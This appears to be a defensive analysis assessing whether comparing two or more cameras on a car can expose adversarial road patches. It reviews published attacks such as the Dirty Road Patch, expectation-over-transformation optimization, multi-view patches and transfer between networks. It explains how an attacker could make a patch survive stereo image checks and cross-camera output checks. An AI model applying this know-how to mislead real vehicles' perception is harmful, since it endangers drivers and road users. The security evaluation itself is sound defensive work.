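The perturbation cancels only if *b*(*Hp*) = *a*(*p*) at every pixel, so the attacker must have drawn it in both images as if it lay on the road. To do that, the attacker needs write access to both images and a good estimate of *H*, updated as the car pitches on its suspension. If the attacker succeeds, the images match those the cameras would have taken of a road with that pattern on it, and comparing their pixels cannot distinguish the two cases. Passing the image check shows, at most, that some flat pattern could have produced both images.

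### Roads, surfaces and cameras that break the assumptions

Some conditions leave a difference after the mapping, even when nobody has touched the images. A defender needs to know whether the patch causes that difference or whether it would appear on the same road without the patch.

Roads are rarely exact planes. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* describes the flat-ground assumption as common in the car industry, with few extensions to curved surfaces, and Pinggera and colleagues call it "often violated". If the road at 20 m is 10 cm higher than the plane under the car, its disparity differs from the prediction by 2.3 pixels. A steady bank causes little error, because the car tilts with the road and *n* stays nearly the same relative to the cameras. But if the road ahead tilts 2 percentage points more than the road under the car, a lane line 1.8 m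 to the high side is 3.6 cm above the predicted plane, and its disparity differs from the prediction by 0.8 pixels.

All of these differences come from the shape of the road. A thin patch follows that shape, so it shifts as much as the asphalt around it, and the bare road would have caused the same mismatch. In the *Lost and Found* tests, a method that depends on one model of the whole road surface produced so many false alarms on difficult roads that its results were off the scale of the plot. The remedy was to test small pieces of the image separately, each with its own plane, and to accept a plane as road if it tilted by up to 25° from the reference. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) uses the same test and notes that it handles uneven ground without a special model. Once the software models the road's real shape, the mismatch at the patch disappears. Each extra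 freedom in the model also makes it easier for a mismatch caused by a digital perturbation to pass as a bump.

Shiny surfaces are a more serious exception, because they violate the assumption that a spot looks equally bright from both cameras. A dull surface hardly changes between the two views, since the lines of sight differ by only about 0.9° for a 30 cm baseline at 20 m. But if a mirror-like wet road reflects a lamp that is 60 m away and 2.8 m above the ground, the reflection appears in the image where the road is 20 m away, with the disparity of an object at 60 m. That disparity is 10 pixels, while the road's is 30.

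*Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) reports that reflections on a polished floor prevent a robot's software from finding the ground plane in its images. Its solution is to measure the plane beforehand, using at least four floor points that a person marks in two images, and then calculate the mapping from the robot's motion. The robot has a single moving camera and was studied indoors, so the size of the effect on asphalt is still unknown. A glossy patch on a dry, dull road could well leave a visible difference between the two views, but so would a puddle or a fresh strip of bitumen, and a patch need not be glossy.

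A print that shows different patterns from different angles would also fail the image check, since the cameras would record different things at the same spot. An attacker has little to gain from one, because a marking that looks the same from everywhere passes the check and is easier to make.

A patch's thickness helps the defender only in a narrow range. In the example with the 30 cm baseline, a disparity error of 0.075 pixels corresponds to 3.5 mm of height, and an error of 0.51 pixels to 2.4 cm. Sato and colleagues propose a printed adhesive sheet of the kind that road crews use on cracks, so its thickness should be closer to 3.5 mm. Even if the software could resolve a few millimetres, it would also detect height differences that small at thick lane paint, repaired asphalt and manhole covers. An obstacle detector could catch a patch several centimetres thick as a bump.

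Poor calibration creates differences everywhere. If one camera turns sideways by 0.01° relative to the other, every disparity in the example changes by 0.35 pixels. Pinggera found that a horizontal offset between the images shifted all the measured disparities by the same amount and left their spread almost unchanged. A vertical offset barely shifted the disparities but increased their spread, markedly so for several of the most accurate methods once the offset exceeded 0.2 pixels. In a well-made stereo camera, the remaining calibration error is small. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Stereo Accuracy and Error Modeling*, a manufacturer's note on its own products, puts it at 0.06 to 0.15 pixels, depending on resolution. Fan and colleagues calibrated theirs by hand and had a mean error of 0.335 pixels. Cameras in different parts of the vehicle's body, such as the windshield and a door pillar, share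 no rigid mount and are likely to have larger errors.

Timing has a similar effect. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 cm in 10 milliseconds. If the second camera takes its image 10 milliseconds later, the road point at 20 m will have moved about 2 pixels down the image.

The car's pitch causes a larger error, but it is easier to remove. Braking that tilts the car by 1° moves the horizon by 35 pixels and the predicted disparity by 7.5 pixels. Software can avoid this error by estimating the road plane from each new pair of images. Fan and colleagues do this by matching distinctive points on the road and fitting a straight line to their disparities. Points on a patch work as well as any others, since they also lie on the road.

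Misalignment also brings back some of the pattern that should have cancelled. Where brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel, a small shift leaves a large difference. If a lane line is 100 units brighter than the asphalt and its edge is blurred over 2 pixels, an error of 0.2 pixels leaves a difference of about 10 units along the edge. The edges of a patch would leave a difference too, but Sato and colleagues kept their pattern darker than the lane lines, so its light stains stand out less from the asphalt. An alarm sensitive enough to react to those stains would react to the genuine lines first. Sahu and colleagues limited their digital attack to 4 or 8 units, so near a lane line, the same 0.2-pixel error could hide the kind of tampering that the image check can detect.

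## Check whether patches already tolerate the gap between two cameras

A flat patch passes the image check for any pair of cameras, but it may not mislead both cameras' networks. The cameras record the patch from different positions, so its size, slant and location differ between their images, and a pattern tuned to one image may do nothing in the other. The output check would then catch the patch. How often this happens depends on how well patches tolerate a change of viewpoint, which researchers have disputed since 2017.

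### The claim that a moving camera defeats adversarial patterns

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a car approaching an altered stop sign would recognize it in most images. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and measured what share of the patterns that had fooled a network as digital images no longer did so. For one kind of pattern, aimed at an object detector, that share rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield. The detector misread one altered sign as a sports ball in two images and identified it correctly in the rest. Lu and colleagues concluded that a majority vote over recent images would protect the car.

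A second camera seems to strengthen this argument. If a pattern works only from a narrow range of positions, two cameras are less likely to both be in that range, so their results should disagree.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 m the detector recognized only 28% of the unaltered signs, so the comparison at that distance rests on few images. Another kind of pattern, aimed at a sign classifier, instead worked better from further away. At 0.5 m, 70% of those signs had lost their effect, but at 1.5 m only 22% had, probably because the pattern was coarser and stayed visible at a distance. Viewing angle was tested only in one small laboratory trial, in which the detector mistook an altered sign for a toilet from a single angle, about 20 cm away. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that angle needed a fuller experiment.

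The four researchers had also tuned each pattern to one digital image, without optimizing it to work from other views. They left open whether patterns that survive a change of view were possible. In December 2017, three of them reported some in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). These patterns misled two standard detectors throughout image sequences and also worked as physical objects, but they needed large changes to the original picture.

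### Optimizing a pattern for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, supplied the general method, which they called expectation over transformation (EOT). It optimizes a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. In their notation, the attacker looks for the altered pattern *x*′ that maximizes

E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] − *λ* E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))].

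Here *x* is the original pattern, and *t* is one way a camera might see it, for example from 20 m away, slightly rotated and in dim light. The attacker chooses a range of such views, and E is the average over that range. *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer *y* for that view. The second term subtracts a penalty for visible change. In it, *d* measures how different *x* and *x*′ look in the same view, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Since no computer can average over every possible view, the optimization draws a new random sample of views at each step.

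Because of the logarithm in its first term, the formula favours a pattern that works moderately well from both camera positions over one that works very well from one and fails from the other. Suppose a pattern gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 through camera A and 0.001 through camera B. Its average logarithm is −3.5. A pattern that reaches only 0.4 through both cameras scores −0.9, which is better.

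For a flat road marking, the change of view is the ground-plane mapping from the previous section, plus changes in light, blur and noise. A lane detector doesn't choose from a list of classes, so an attack on one replaces *P* with a measure of how far the detected lane has moved.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a standard image classifier. They altered 1,000 photographs and simulated 1,000 random views of each, scaling it by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotating it by up to 22.5° either way and varying the brightness and noise. On average, 96.4% of the views produced the chosen wrong answer. The average fell to 83.4% for 3D computer models seen from any side, and the rate was much lower for some objects. They then 3D-printed two objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong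 label in 16. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

If each view of the turtle were an independent trial, images from two cameras would both be classified as a rifle 67% of the time. The rate should be higher for neighbouring cameras, because their images are nearly the same. An attacker must also make both cameras give the same wrong answer, since the output check reacts when two lanes give different wrong answers. EOT helps with this because it pushes all the sampled views towards one chosen answer.

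A defender can use the method's limits. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the chosen range, and widening the range generally requires a more visible change to the pattern. But an attacker who knows where the cameras sit can include their positions in the range.

### Eighty driving scenarios with one dashcam

Sato and colleagues tested these ideas on lane centering in their study of the Dirty Road Patch attack. They took 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from a public set of drives in a Toyota RAV4. The camera was the dashcam that OpenPilot ran on at the time. For each clip they made one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which gave 80 scenarios.

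On highways, the study counted a patch as successful if it moved the car 0.735 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the criterion given in the introduction. On local roads, where the study assumed lanes 2.7 m wide, 0.285 m was enough. The patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios under the strictest of three limits on how conspicuous they could be, and in 100% under the other two. Successful patches took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car that far. OpenPilot processes 20 images per second, so a patch had to work through roughly 18 consecutive images as the car drove over it.

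A car that steers off its original path sees the road from positions that no camera recorded. To simulate those images, the researchers mapped each recorded image to a view from above, as if the road were flat, and inserted the patch. They then shifted and rotated the view to match the car's simulated movement and mapped it back to the driver's view. A defender would use the same flat-road geometry to predict what a second camera sees. A patch maker can use it to compute the patch's appearance from that camera and include it in the optimization.

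The shared geometry also limits the evidence, because the simulated images contain no bumps, glossy surfaces or other departures from the flat-road model. The success rates therefore do not measure how much those would weaken a patch. Two other experiments do not depend on synthesized images. In one, the driving simulator LGSVL rendered its own images of the patched road, and the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. In the other, the researchers filmed a printed patch with the real dashcam on a paper model of a road at 1:12 scale. They have not tested a full-size patch on a road with a moving car, and the attack on the Camry described in the introduction was simulated.

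Several tests measured how well the patches tolerate a change of viewpoint. In the first, Sato and colleagues added random errors to the car's position at every control step, without remaking the patches. The attacks still succeeded 97.5% of the time when the car's path differed from the expected one by 34 cm on average, which changed the angle to the patch by 2.0°, and 95% of the time when the differences were 1 m and 5.8°. They also started the car from 27 positions spread across the lane and slightly along it. The success rate was 98 to 100% from the middle of the lane and 88 to 94% near its edges.

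The model road gives the closest comparison with a second camera. The team placed the dashcam at 45 positions, equivalent to distances of 5 to 9 m from the patch and up to 0.7 m either side of the lane's centre. Without the patch, OpenPilot's steering command was 0.9° to the right. With it, the command was between 23.2° and 26.1° to the left at every position. The two outermost positions at each distance were 1.4 m apart at full scale, about the distance from the middle of a windshield to a door pillar, yet their commands differed by only 0.3° to 1.6°. Comparing those two outputs would have shown close agreement on a turn of about 25° that the road did not require.

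The researchers moved one camera between these positions and used the same network each time. OpenPilot's network also passes information from each image to the next, so a stationary scene gives its output time to settle. On a moving car, the outputs from two cameras might differ more.

### Why sampling views of a single image did much worse

One comparison in the study suggests that EOT may not fully solve the viewpoint problem for an attacker. Sato and colleagues also optimized patches for random views of a single camera image, shifted by up to 0.735 m on highways and 0.285 m on local roads and changed in angle by up to 5.8°. They repeated this for each image that showed the whole patch and kept the best result. The table compares these patches with patches they optimized over the whole approach, for different patch lengths.

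| Length of the patch | Random views of one image | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0% | 66.25% |
| 18 m | 8.75% | 82.5% |
| 24 m | 21.25% | 90.75% |
| 36 m | 50% | 100% |

The 90.75% is probably a misprint, since no number of successes out of 80 gives that figure, but it does not affect the comparison.

Sato and colleagues attribute the gap to the car's reaction to the patch. The patch has to mislead the network in many images in a row, and each time it succeeds, the car moves, which changes the next view. A car pushed to the left sees the patch from further left and at a new heading. Random sampling optimizes the patch for views on both sides, including many that the car never reaches, while the full method simulates the car's path and optimizes for the views along it.

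The sampling range is another reason. The shifts along the road were no larger than the sideways ones, at most 0.735 m, while a car travels 1 m between images at 72 km/h and 1.45 m at 65 mph (105 km/h). The random views therefore did not cover even the next image, let alone the roughly 18 m that a car covers in 0.9 seconds at 72 km/h. Athalye and colleagues warn that nothing is guaranteed outside the chosen range.

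The poor results show that a patch optimized for too few views fails as the car approaches, but not that a second camera would expose it at any one moment, because the study did not run a second camera alongside the first. The patches that worked over the whole approach had to tolerate far larger changes in distance than the gap between two windshield cameras produces. To compare those changes with the gap usefully, we have to look at the angles.

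### The angle between two cameras

Two cameras side by side see a spot on the road from directions that differ by about arctan(*B*/*Z*), where *B* is the baseline and *Z* the distance to the spot. The table gives this angle at 20 m and at 7 m, the distance from the car to the start of the patch in the first image of each scenario. The last row uses a baseline within the 1 to 1.5 m range estimated earlier for a door-pillar camera.

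| Baseline | Angle at 20 m | Angle at 7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.1° | 0.4° |
| 30 cm | 0.9° | 2.5° |
| 70 cm | 2.0° | 5.7° |
| 1.2 m | 3.4° | 9.7° |

Two cameras up to 70 cm apart see a patch at angles that differ by no more than 5.8°. The patches had a 95% success rate in a test where the angle averaged 5.8°, which means the car saw the patch at larger angles in some images. Road cameras less than 5 cm apart, like those in the comma four, see the patch at almost the same angle.

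Close to the car, driving forward can shift the image about as much as switching between two cameras. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a point on the lane line 1.8 m to the side and 7 m ahead shifts 86 pixels sideways when the car moves forward 1 m. The same point also shifts 86 pixels between two cameras 30 cm apart. However, the car's movement leaves the middle of the lane in place and enlarges everything around it, while the second camera shifts the whole width of the road at that distance. At 20 m, the car's movement shifts the point only 9 pixels and the second camera shifts it 30. Still, the comparison gives an idea of how much change a patch must survive from one image to the next to work at all.

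Once the patch is nearer than about 12 m, a door-pillar camera sees it from beyond the angles that Sato and colleagues tested with moving cars. However, a camera that points 10° inwards sees both lane lines only from about 15 m ahead, where the angle is 4.6°. Closer to the car, an assessor would have to compare a single lane line from outside the tested range. Sato and colleagues also tested a camera on a model road, 0.7 m to the side at a distance of 5 m, which is an angle of 8°, and the patch still worked there.

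The front bumper camera is mounted lower, a difference the table leaves out. With the positions assumed earlier, the windshield camera looks down at an angle of 4.0° to a road point 20 m ahead of it, and the bumper camera looks down at 1.9° to the same point. With the focal length above, a metre of road there fills 7 rows of pixels in the windshield image and under 4 in the bumper image. As it approaches, the windshield camera never gets a view this flat with the road at the same width. A patch made only for the windshield camera might therefore fail through the bumper camera, and Sato and colleagues report no figure for this in their tests. An attacker could simulate the bumper view too by changing the camera height in the same mapping.

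### A different sensor behind the second lens

When two cameras differ in focal length, resolution or image processing, a patch has to work across sensors as well as viewpoints. Sato and colleagues did not test this, because they used the same model of dashcam for the recordings and the photographs of the model road. This matters for cars that pair an ordinary camera with a telephoto or wide-angle one, because the two cameras sit close together but record quite different images.

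A longer focal length changes the image differently than driving closer does. A telephoto lens with twice the focal length shows a marking 20 m away at the same width as an ordinary lens shows it at 10 m. But each metre along the road covers only half as many rows in the telephoto image (6.5 instead of 13 for the example camera in the section on overlap). Optimizing a patch over the ordinary camera's approach never includes this view, so the patch's effect on a network that reads the telephoto image is an open question, even though the angle between the two cameras is close to zero.

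Resolution may matter less, since the network often receives a smaller image than the camera records. The version of OpenPilot in the study fed 512-by-256-pixel images to its lane network. A sharper second camera adds little if its software reduces the image to the same size.

The study has some indirect evidence on image processing. The researchers lit the model road in 12 ways, from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly the range from sunset to a cloudy midday. The steering command stayed between 20.2° and 24.5° to the left. The dashcam adjusts its exposure automatically, which kept the images similar in all but the two darkest conditions. The researchers note that this made the patch more robust. Two cameras that each adjust their own exposure would tend to even out differences in brightness in the same way.

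They also tried five defences that alter each image before the network receives it: JPEG compression, coarser colour values, added noise, blurring, and a second network that compresses and rebuilds the image. When each defence was mild enough that the car still drove correctly in every patch-free scenario, the attacks succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. Two cameras can differ in these same ways, through stronger compression or a softer lens, so modest differences are unlikely to protect the second camera. However, the test altered images from only one camera, and a real change of sensor alters several properties at once.

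Recent work on other tasks suggests that the sensor can matter more than these results imply. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), which concerns vehicles seen from above, cites a study in which differences between cameras' image processing strongly affected how reliably patches worked. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashcam. Printed colours differed from the digital ones, and most pixels changed between two consecutive pictures of the same scene. Both effects can weaken a patch. The pixel changes also occur within a single camera, so any patch that works throughout a vehicle's approach has already overcome them to some degree.

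*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that patches against segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a road scene, work whatever the image size. Patches trained on crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels also worked on full images of 1,024 by 2,048. This is weaker evidence for a pair of cameras than it sounds, because the full image is wider but no taller. The test probably changed how much of the scene was visible but not how large objects appeared, whereas a telephoto lens changes both.

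Among newer attacks on lane detection, the one in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) comes closest to testing a change of sensor, although the paper does not compare two cameras. The attack uses gaps of sunlight inside a shadow on the road, which lane detectors mistake for markings. It worked in a simulator and on a miniature road, and on a real road it drew a car fitted with a comma 3X, an earlier device in the same line as the comma four, out of its lane. Bright, simple shapes like these should carry over between cameras more easily than fine texture because they stay visible when an image is small or blurry. For the same reason, the coarse sign pattern in the 2017 experiment by Lu and colleagues held up better at a distance than the fine one.

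### A different network behind the second camera

Two cameras may also feed different networks, in which case a patch made for one network has to work on the other. Sato and colleagues tested this with the lane networks from three versions of OpenPilot. The oldest had 1.6 million parameters in 49 layers, and the largest had 4.2 million in 124. Patches made for one version succeeded 63% of the time on average against the other two, compared with 90 to 100% against the version they were made for.

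If a car ran two of these networks on two cameras, a patch made for one would leave the other driving correctly in roughly a third of cases, and an output check could catch many of those. The check might catch more if the networks came from different suppliers, since these three came from the same developer and may have more in common. It might catch fewer because a patch that fails to push the car over the line may still shift the lane on both cameras far enough to keep their outputs close together.

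Sato and Chen tested a wider range of designs, with one network from each of the four families described in the introduction. Patches made with full knowledge of each network reduced its accuracy from 94% to 51%, from 89% to 58%, from 87% to 36% and from 72% to 53%. Each network was attacked with its own patches, so the figures do not measure whether one patch could mislead two networks.

The newer results on transfer between networks come from other driving tasks and disagree widely. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four networks that plan a car's path from camera images. The attack added one fixed digital perturbation to every image from one camera. The study optimized a perturbation on each network and applied it unchanged to the other three, which gave 12 combinations. Transfer was close to zero between different designs and partial within one family of related designs. Similarly, the patches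 in the segmentation study were of practical use only against the network they were trained on.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) found strong transfer instead. Its patches, trained on one group of driving models, controlled two other models in simulation on four routes. On a scale where 100% means the car completed the whole attack, one of the two models reached 100% on every route and the other between 79 and 100%. These patches are visible objects, and the training varied their brightness, contrast and size, whereas the perturbation in *Off the Rails* changes pixels in ways that may depend on fine details of one network. That difference may explain part of the disagreement, although the two studies also used different networks and measures. The physical test in *Beyond Crash* showed the patch on a phone screen, so the result does not carry over directly to a marking on asphalt.

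*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) used flat posters styled to look like road surface to make camera-based detectors report objects that were not there. It generated 500 posters from one detector, chose the 10 most effective and tried them on others. The posters transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone (the part of the network that turns an image into general features) or used the same method to convert camera images into a bird's-eye view.

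*AdvScene* (2026) optimized patches from one view of a scene and then placed them in other scenes with the same type of object. Their success rate dropped almost to the level without any patch. This failure to transfer does not make a second camera more useful, because two cameras on the same car see the same stretch of road, and both images contain the background the patch was made for. It also does not hinder an attacker who prepares a patch for one location.

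The most useful thing for a designer to vary between the two cameras is therefore the network, provided that the attacker does not know both networks. An attacker who has both can average over them, just as EOT averages over views, and would no longer need the patch to transfer from one to the other. When a supplier claims that two cameras check each other, an assessor should ask whether their networks share a backbone or training data and whether the supplier has tested patches made against both at once. Experiments that ran several cameras at once give more direct evidence than any of these single-camera results.

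## Weigh the experiments that used several cameras

Several research groups have run more direct experiments, showing one patch to several cameras or to a network that takes in several camera images. Almost all of them studied object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as people and cars, so their results apply to lane detection only by analogy. A patch made for one view often failed in a very different view, but patches made for several views did better. Merging the views in one network did not reliably protect against the patches.

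### Patches made for a single view

The best evidence that a second view protects against patches comes from Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*. They took an existing kind of patch that hides people from the object detector YOLOv2 and optimized it on one view from Wildtrack, a public dataset in which seven cameras film the same pedestrians. They pasted the patch digitally onto the people in one view and calculated how it would look in the others, using a perspective mapping of the same form as the ground-plane mapping. Then they measured recall, the percentage of people visible in both views that the detector still found.

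Because they put patches on people's fronts and backs, they split the cameras into two groups, each with its own reference view.

| Camera | Recall without patch | Recall with patch | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 17.4% | 1.0% | 94% |
| 7 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 84% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 15.9% | 48% |
| 6 | 7.6% | 4.0% | 47% |
| 5 (reference) | 43.4% | 9.7% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 10.3% | 58% |
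| 2 | 23.0% | 20.9% | 9% |

The patch was less effective in every camera it had not been placed for, but the size of the drop varied widely. Detection in camera 7 suffered almost as much as in its reference view, while detection in camera 2 barely changed. The baseline is poor, since even without a patch the detector missed more than half of the people in every view, and in camera 6 it found only one in thirteen.

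To isolate the effect of angle, the team photographed 18 people from seven directions and two distances, 252 photographs in all. Without a patch, the detector found everyone. A patch made for the straight-on view cut recall from that view to 39%. From 30° to either side, recall was 92 to 93%, so the patch had lost nearly all its effect. Recall fell again at the most oblique angles, to 71% at 5° and 83% at 175°. With at most 36 photographs per direction, a few more or fewer detections would change these figures noticeably.

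The researchers also optimized a patch on two views, one square on and one 30° away. It worked better than the other patch in the square-on view, where recall fell to 28%, but it hid nobody in the 30° view. Two training views were evidently not enough for this method, although Tarchoun and colleagues still expect that more views or geometric transformations would help an attacker.

They recommend that defenders use detectors that combine the data from all views, arguing that an attacker then has to succeed in every view. Three of the four authors tested a digital patch against such a detector in 2022. Răduţoiu and colleagues, summarizing that study, report that a patch optimized against a single-view detector did poorly against the multi-view one, and that the attack weakened as the patch appeared in fewer of the views.

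These findings apply well to surveillance cameras on opposite sides of a square, but they don't cover the small angles between a car's forward cameras. Two forward cameras looking at road 20 m ahead differ by a few degrees at most, while the smallest change of angle in the controlled test was 25°, between the most oblique directions, and the change around the square-on view was 30°. The patches also weren't trained for a range of views.

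### Patches made for three views at once

Răduţoiu and colleagues tested patches designed for several cameras. They stood three webcams in a line, 70 cm apart, to imitate the front cameras of a self-driving car, and connected each to its own copy of YOLOv3, a later version of the detector described above. They showed the patches on a computer screen in front of the middle camera. Each patch was meant to make the detector report a person, car, traffic light or stop sign that was not there. The researchers had full access to the detector while making the patches.

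The experiments compared three ways of making patches. ShapeShifter, an earlier method, optimizes a pattern over changes in colour, size and position, with slight rotations and shears. Transcender renders the pattern on three-dimensional objects seen by a moving virtual camera. Transcender-MC applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to the whole set of cameras by rendering three such views at every step, one for each camera, and optimizing the pattern for all of them together.

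The researchers counted a camera as fooled if its detector reported the intended object with over 50% confidence. They called a patch "working" if it fooled at least one camera and "strong" if it fooled all three. They counted each patch separately at each of three distances.

| Method | Working | Strong | Strong as a share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 51% | 22% | 43% |
| Transcender-MC | 71% | 33% | 46% |

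The last column matters most for an output check. When a Transcender-MC patch fooled any camera, it fooled all three 46% of the time. In the other 54% of cases, at least one detector did not report the false object, so software comparing the three outputs could have raised an alarm. With ShapeShifter, the detectors disagreed in 57% of such cases. Optimizing for three views produced many more working patches but made the cameras agree only slightly more often.

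The paper's figures for the intermediate method, Transcender, contradict each other. One passage gives it 51% working and 22% strong patches, the same figures other passages give for ShapeShifter. Another gives it 26% strong patches. The paper also gives 38% as the share of Transcender's working patches that were strong, which fits neither 22 out of 51 nor the table above, but would fit 26% strong and about 68% working. Most likely, someone copied ShapeShifter's figures into the wrong sentence. The comparison between ShapeShifter and Transcender-MC does not depend on Transcender's figures.

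The averages include every patch the researchers generated, 512 with ShapeShifter and 896 with Transcender-MC. Many of these were poor, and an attacker would pick a good one. To rank the patches, the researchers multiplied the number of fooled cameras by the sum of the three detectors' confidences, for a score between 0 and 9. A patch can score above 5 only if it fooled all three cameras, because the confidences cannot sum to more than 2.5 when it fooled two. The best fifth of the Transcender-MC patches averaged 5.8 over the four classes. Those imitating a person averaged 7.2, so they must have fooled all three cameras most of the time, while those imitating a traffic light averaged only 3.8.

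The choice of object also sometimes mattered more than training for several views. For cars, the best fifth of the ShapeShifter patches averaged 7.3, compared with 6.4 for Transcender-MC, although they had not been optimized for three cameras. The authors suspect that a detector forms clearer representations of objects that appear often in its training data, and people and cars were by far the most common of the four. Lane lines are among the most common objects in a lane detector's training images, so this would favour the attacker if their explanation is right, but nobody has tested it on lanes.

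In a harder test, the researchers rendered the patches on a billboard, a traffic sign and a T-shirt turned to random angles, and showed those images on the screen. On the billboard, the flattest of the three, 2% of the Transcender-MC patches for traffic lights fooled every camera, as did 6% of those for stop signs, 7% for cars and 22% for people. On the traffic sign, the figures ranged from 4% to 40%. The share for ShapeShifter's patches for people fell from 48% when the screen showed them directly to 3% on the billboard.

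That is good evidence that slanted views weaken a patch, but the test doesn't fully reproduce three cameras looking at a slanted billboard. A real billboard turned to the left faces the left camera more squarely than the right one, but a picture of a turned billboard on a flat screen looks turned to all three cameras. The outer cameras also see the screen itself at an angle. The test therefore probably weakened the patch more than turning a real billboard would.

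All three webcams fed identical detectors, and different detectors might disagree more often. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured how well a patch works on a detector it was not made for, using one image at a time. They optimized a patch on two detectors and tried it on a third, SSD. On a public set of photographs, SSD's average precision, which rewards correct detections and penalizes false ones, was 57% with a plain grey patch and 32% with theirs. An older patch made on only one detector lowered it to 37%. A car with different detectors is still exposed to patches made on several others, though less than a car with identical ones.

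### The laboratory angles were much wider than a car's

The screen is 100, 150 and 200 cm from the middle camera in the paper's text, but 50, 100 and 150 cm in the caption of the figure that compares the distances. The larger distances are more plausible. At 50 cm, the middle of the screen would be 54° to the side of an outer camera facing straight ahead, so that camera would need a field of view of more than 109° to see it.

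At the distances given in the text, neighbouring webcams viewed the screen from directions 19° apart at 2 m, 25° at 1.5 m and 35° at 1 m. The angle between the two outer cameras was twice as large. Forward cameras with the same 70 cm spacing view a spot on the road 20 m ahead from directions only 2.0° apart. Two road cameras 5 cm apart, as in the comma four, would view an object from directions 19° apart only if it were 14 cm away. A windshield camera and a door-pillar camera 1.2 m apart would reach that angle at 3.4 m, where the hood may still hide the road from the windshield camera.

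Experiments by Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that a patch loses effect as the angle widens. If so, the webcams should have disagreed more often than a car's forward cameras would, and the 54% probably overestimates how often comparing a car's cameras would expose a patch. No simple factor could correct the estimate, because the laboratory patches imitated objects and stood upright.

The 2.0° difference in viewing direction also leaves out how differently flat markings seen at a shallow angle can lean in two images. A line on the road that runs straight away from one camera is vertical in that camera's image. In the image from a camera 70 cm to the side and 1.4 m above the road, the same line leans by arctan(0.7 / 1.4), or about 27°, at any distance. The lean is 12° at a spacing of 30 cm and 2° at 5 cm. Two images of a road patch can therefore differ more than the 2.0° suggests.

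A road patch appears to lean differently in a second camera mounted to one side, but this does not make the second camera a useful check. A single camera sees the same leaning whenever the car moves sideways in its lane, and the Dirty Road Patch mostly kept working through sideways shifts of that size. The webcam experiment used an upright screen, so it tested neither this leaning nor the steep foreshortening of the road, which a windshield camera views from only 4° above the surface at 20 m ahead.

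### Networks that merge the camera images

Merging the camera images into one bird's-eye view might itself protect a car, if the unaffected views outweighed the affected one. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with seven detectors on nuScenes, a public set of drives recorded with six cameras around the car.

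The researchers looked at objects in the overlap between neighbouring cameras. For each object, they defined a flat patch at a position in three-dimensional space, facing the car, and calculated how it would appear in each camera's image. The patch therefore had the right shape and position in both views, as a real one would. It covered a fixed share of the object, either 5% or 10%.

The table gives nuScenes detection scores only for objects in the overlap between camera views. The score combines average precision with measures of how accurately the software judged the objects it found, such as their position and speed. A perfect detector would get 100.

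| Detector | How it uses the cameras | No patch | 5% patch | 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Each image separately | 32.5 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| BEVDet | Merged bird's-eye view | 33.8 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| BEVDepth | Merged bird's-eye view | 37.7 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| BEVFormer | Merged bird's-eye view | 45.0 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| DETR3D | Merged, without a bird's-eye view | 39.1 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| BEVFusion | Merged with lidar in a bird's-eye view | 66.4 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
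| TransFusion | Merged with lidar, without a bird's-eye view | 66.8 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

All the detectors that merge camera images scored higher than FCOS3D without a patch, but the camera-only ones among them all scored lower than FCOS3D with the largest patch. FCOS3D kept 54% of its score, while BEVDet, which merges images, kept 18%. Merging helped these networks in normal conditions but left them weaker against a patch that was consistent across the views.

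The researchers examined BEVFormer's internal map during an attack on image pixels and saw strong signals in empty places, which the network then reported as objects. They attribute this to the bird's-eye view, which covers all the space around the car and so gives an attacker many empty places to disturb. The two lidar detectors held up far better, and TransFusion, which first proposes objects from lidar alone, was hardly affected. This supports checking a camera against a different kind of sensor rather than a second camera.

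The attack was close to a worst case because the researchers had full access to each detector (a white-box attack) and made new patches for every frame, whereas a printed marking cannot change between frames. In another test they gave each object one fixed set of patches for a whole sequence, and BEVFormer did much better. With 10% patches, its score fell from 47.9 to 29.0, while DETR3D's fell from 42.2 to 23.2. BEVFormer also uses bird's-eye views from earlier moments, which Zhu and colleagues think makes it harder to find a patch that works throughout a sequence. BEVDet, which does not use earlier views, still fell from 37.2 to 5.9. These scores include objects outside the overlap, so a reader cannot subtract one experiment's scores from the other's.

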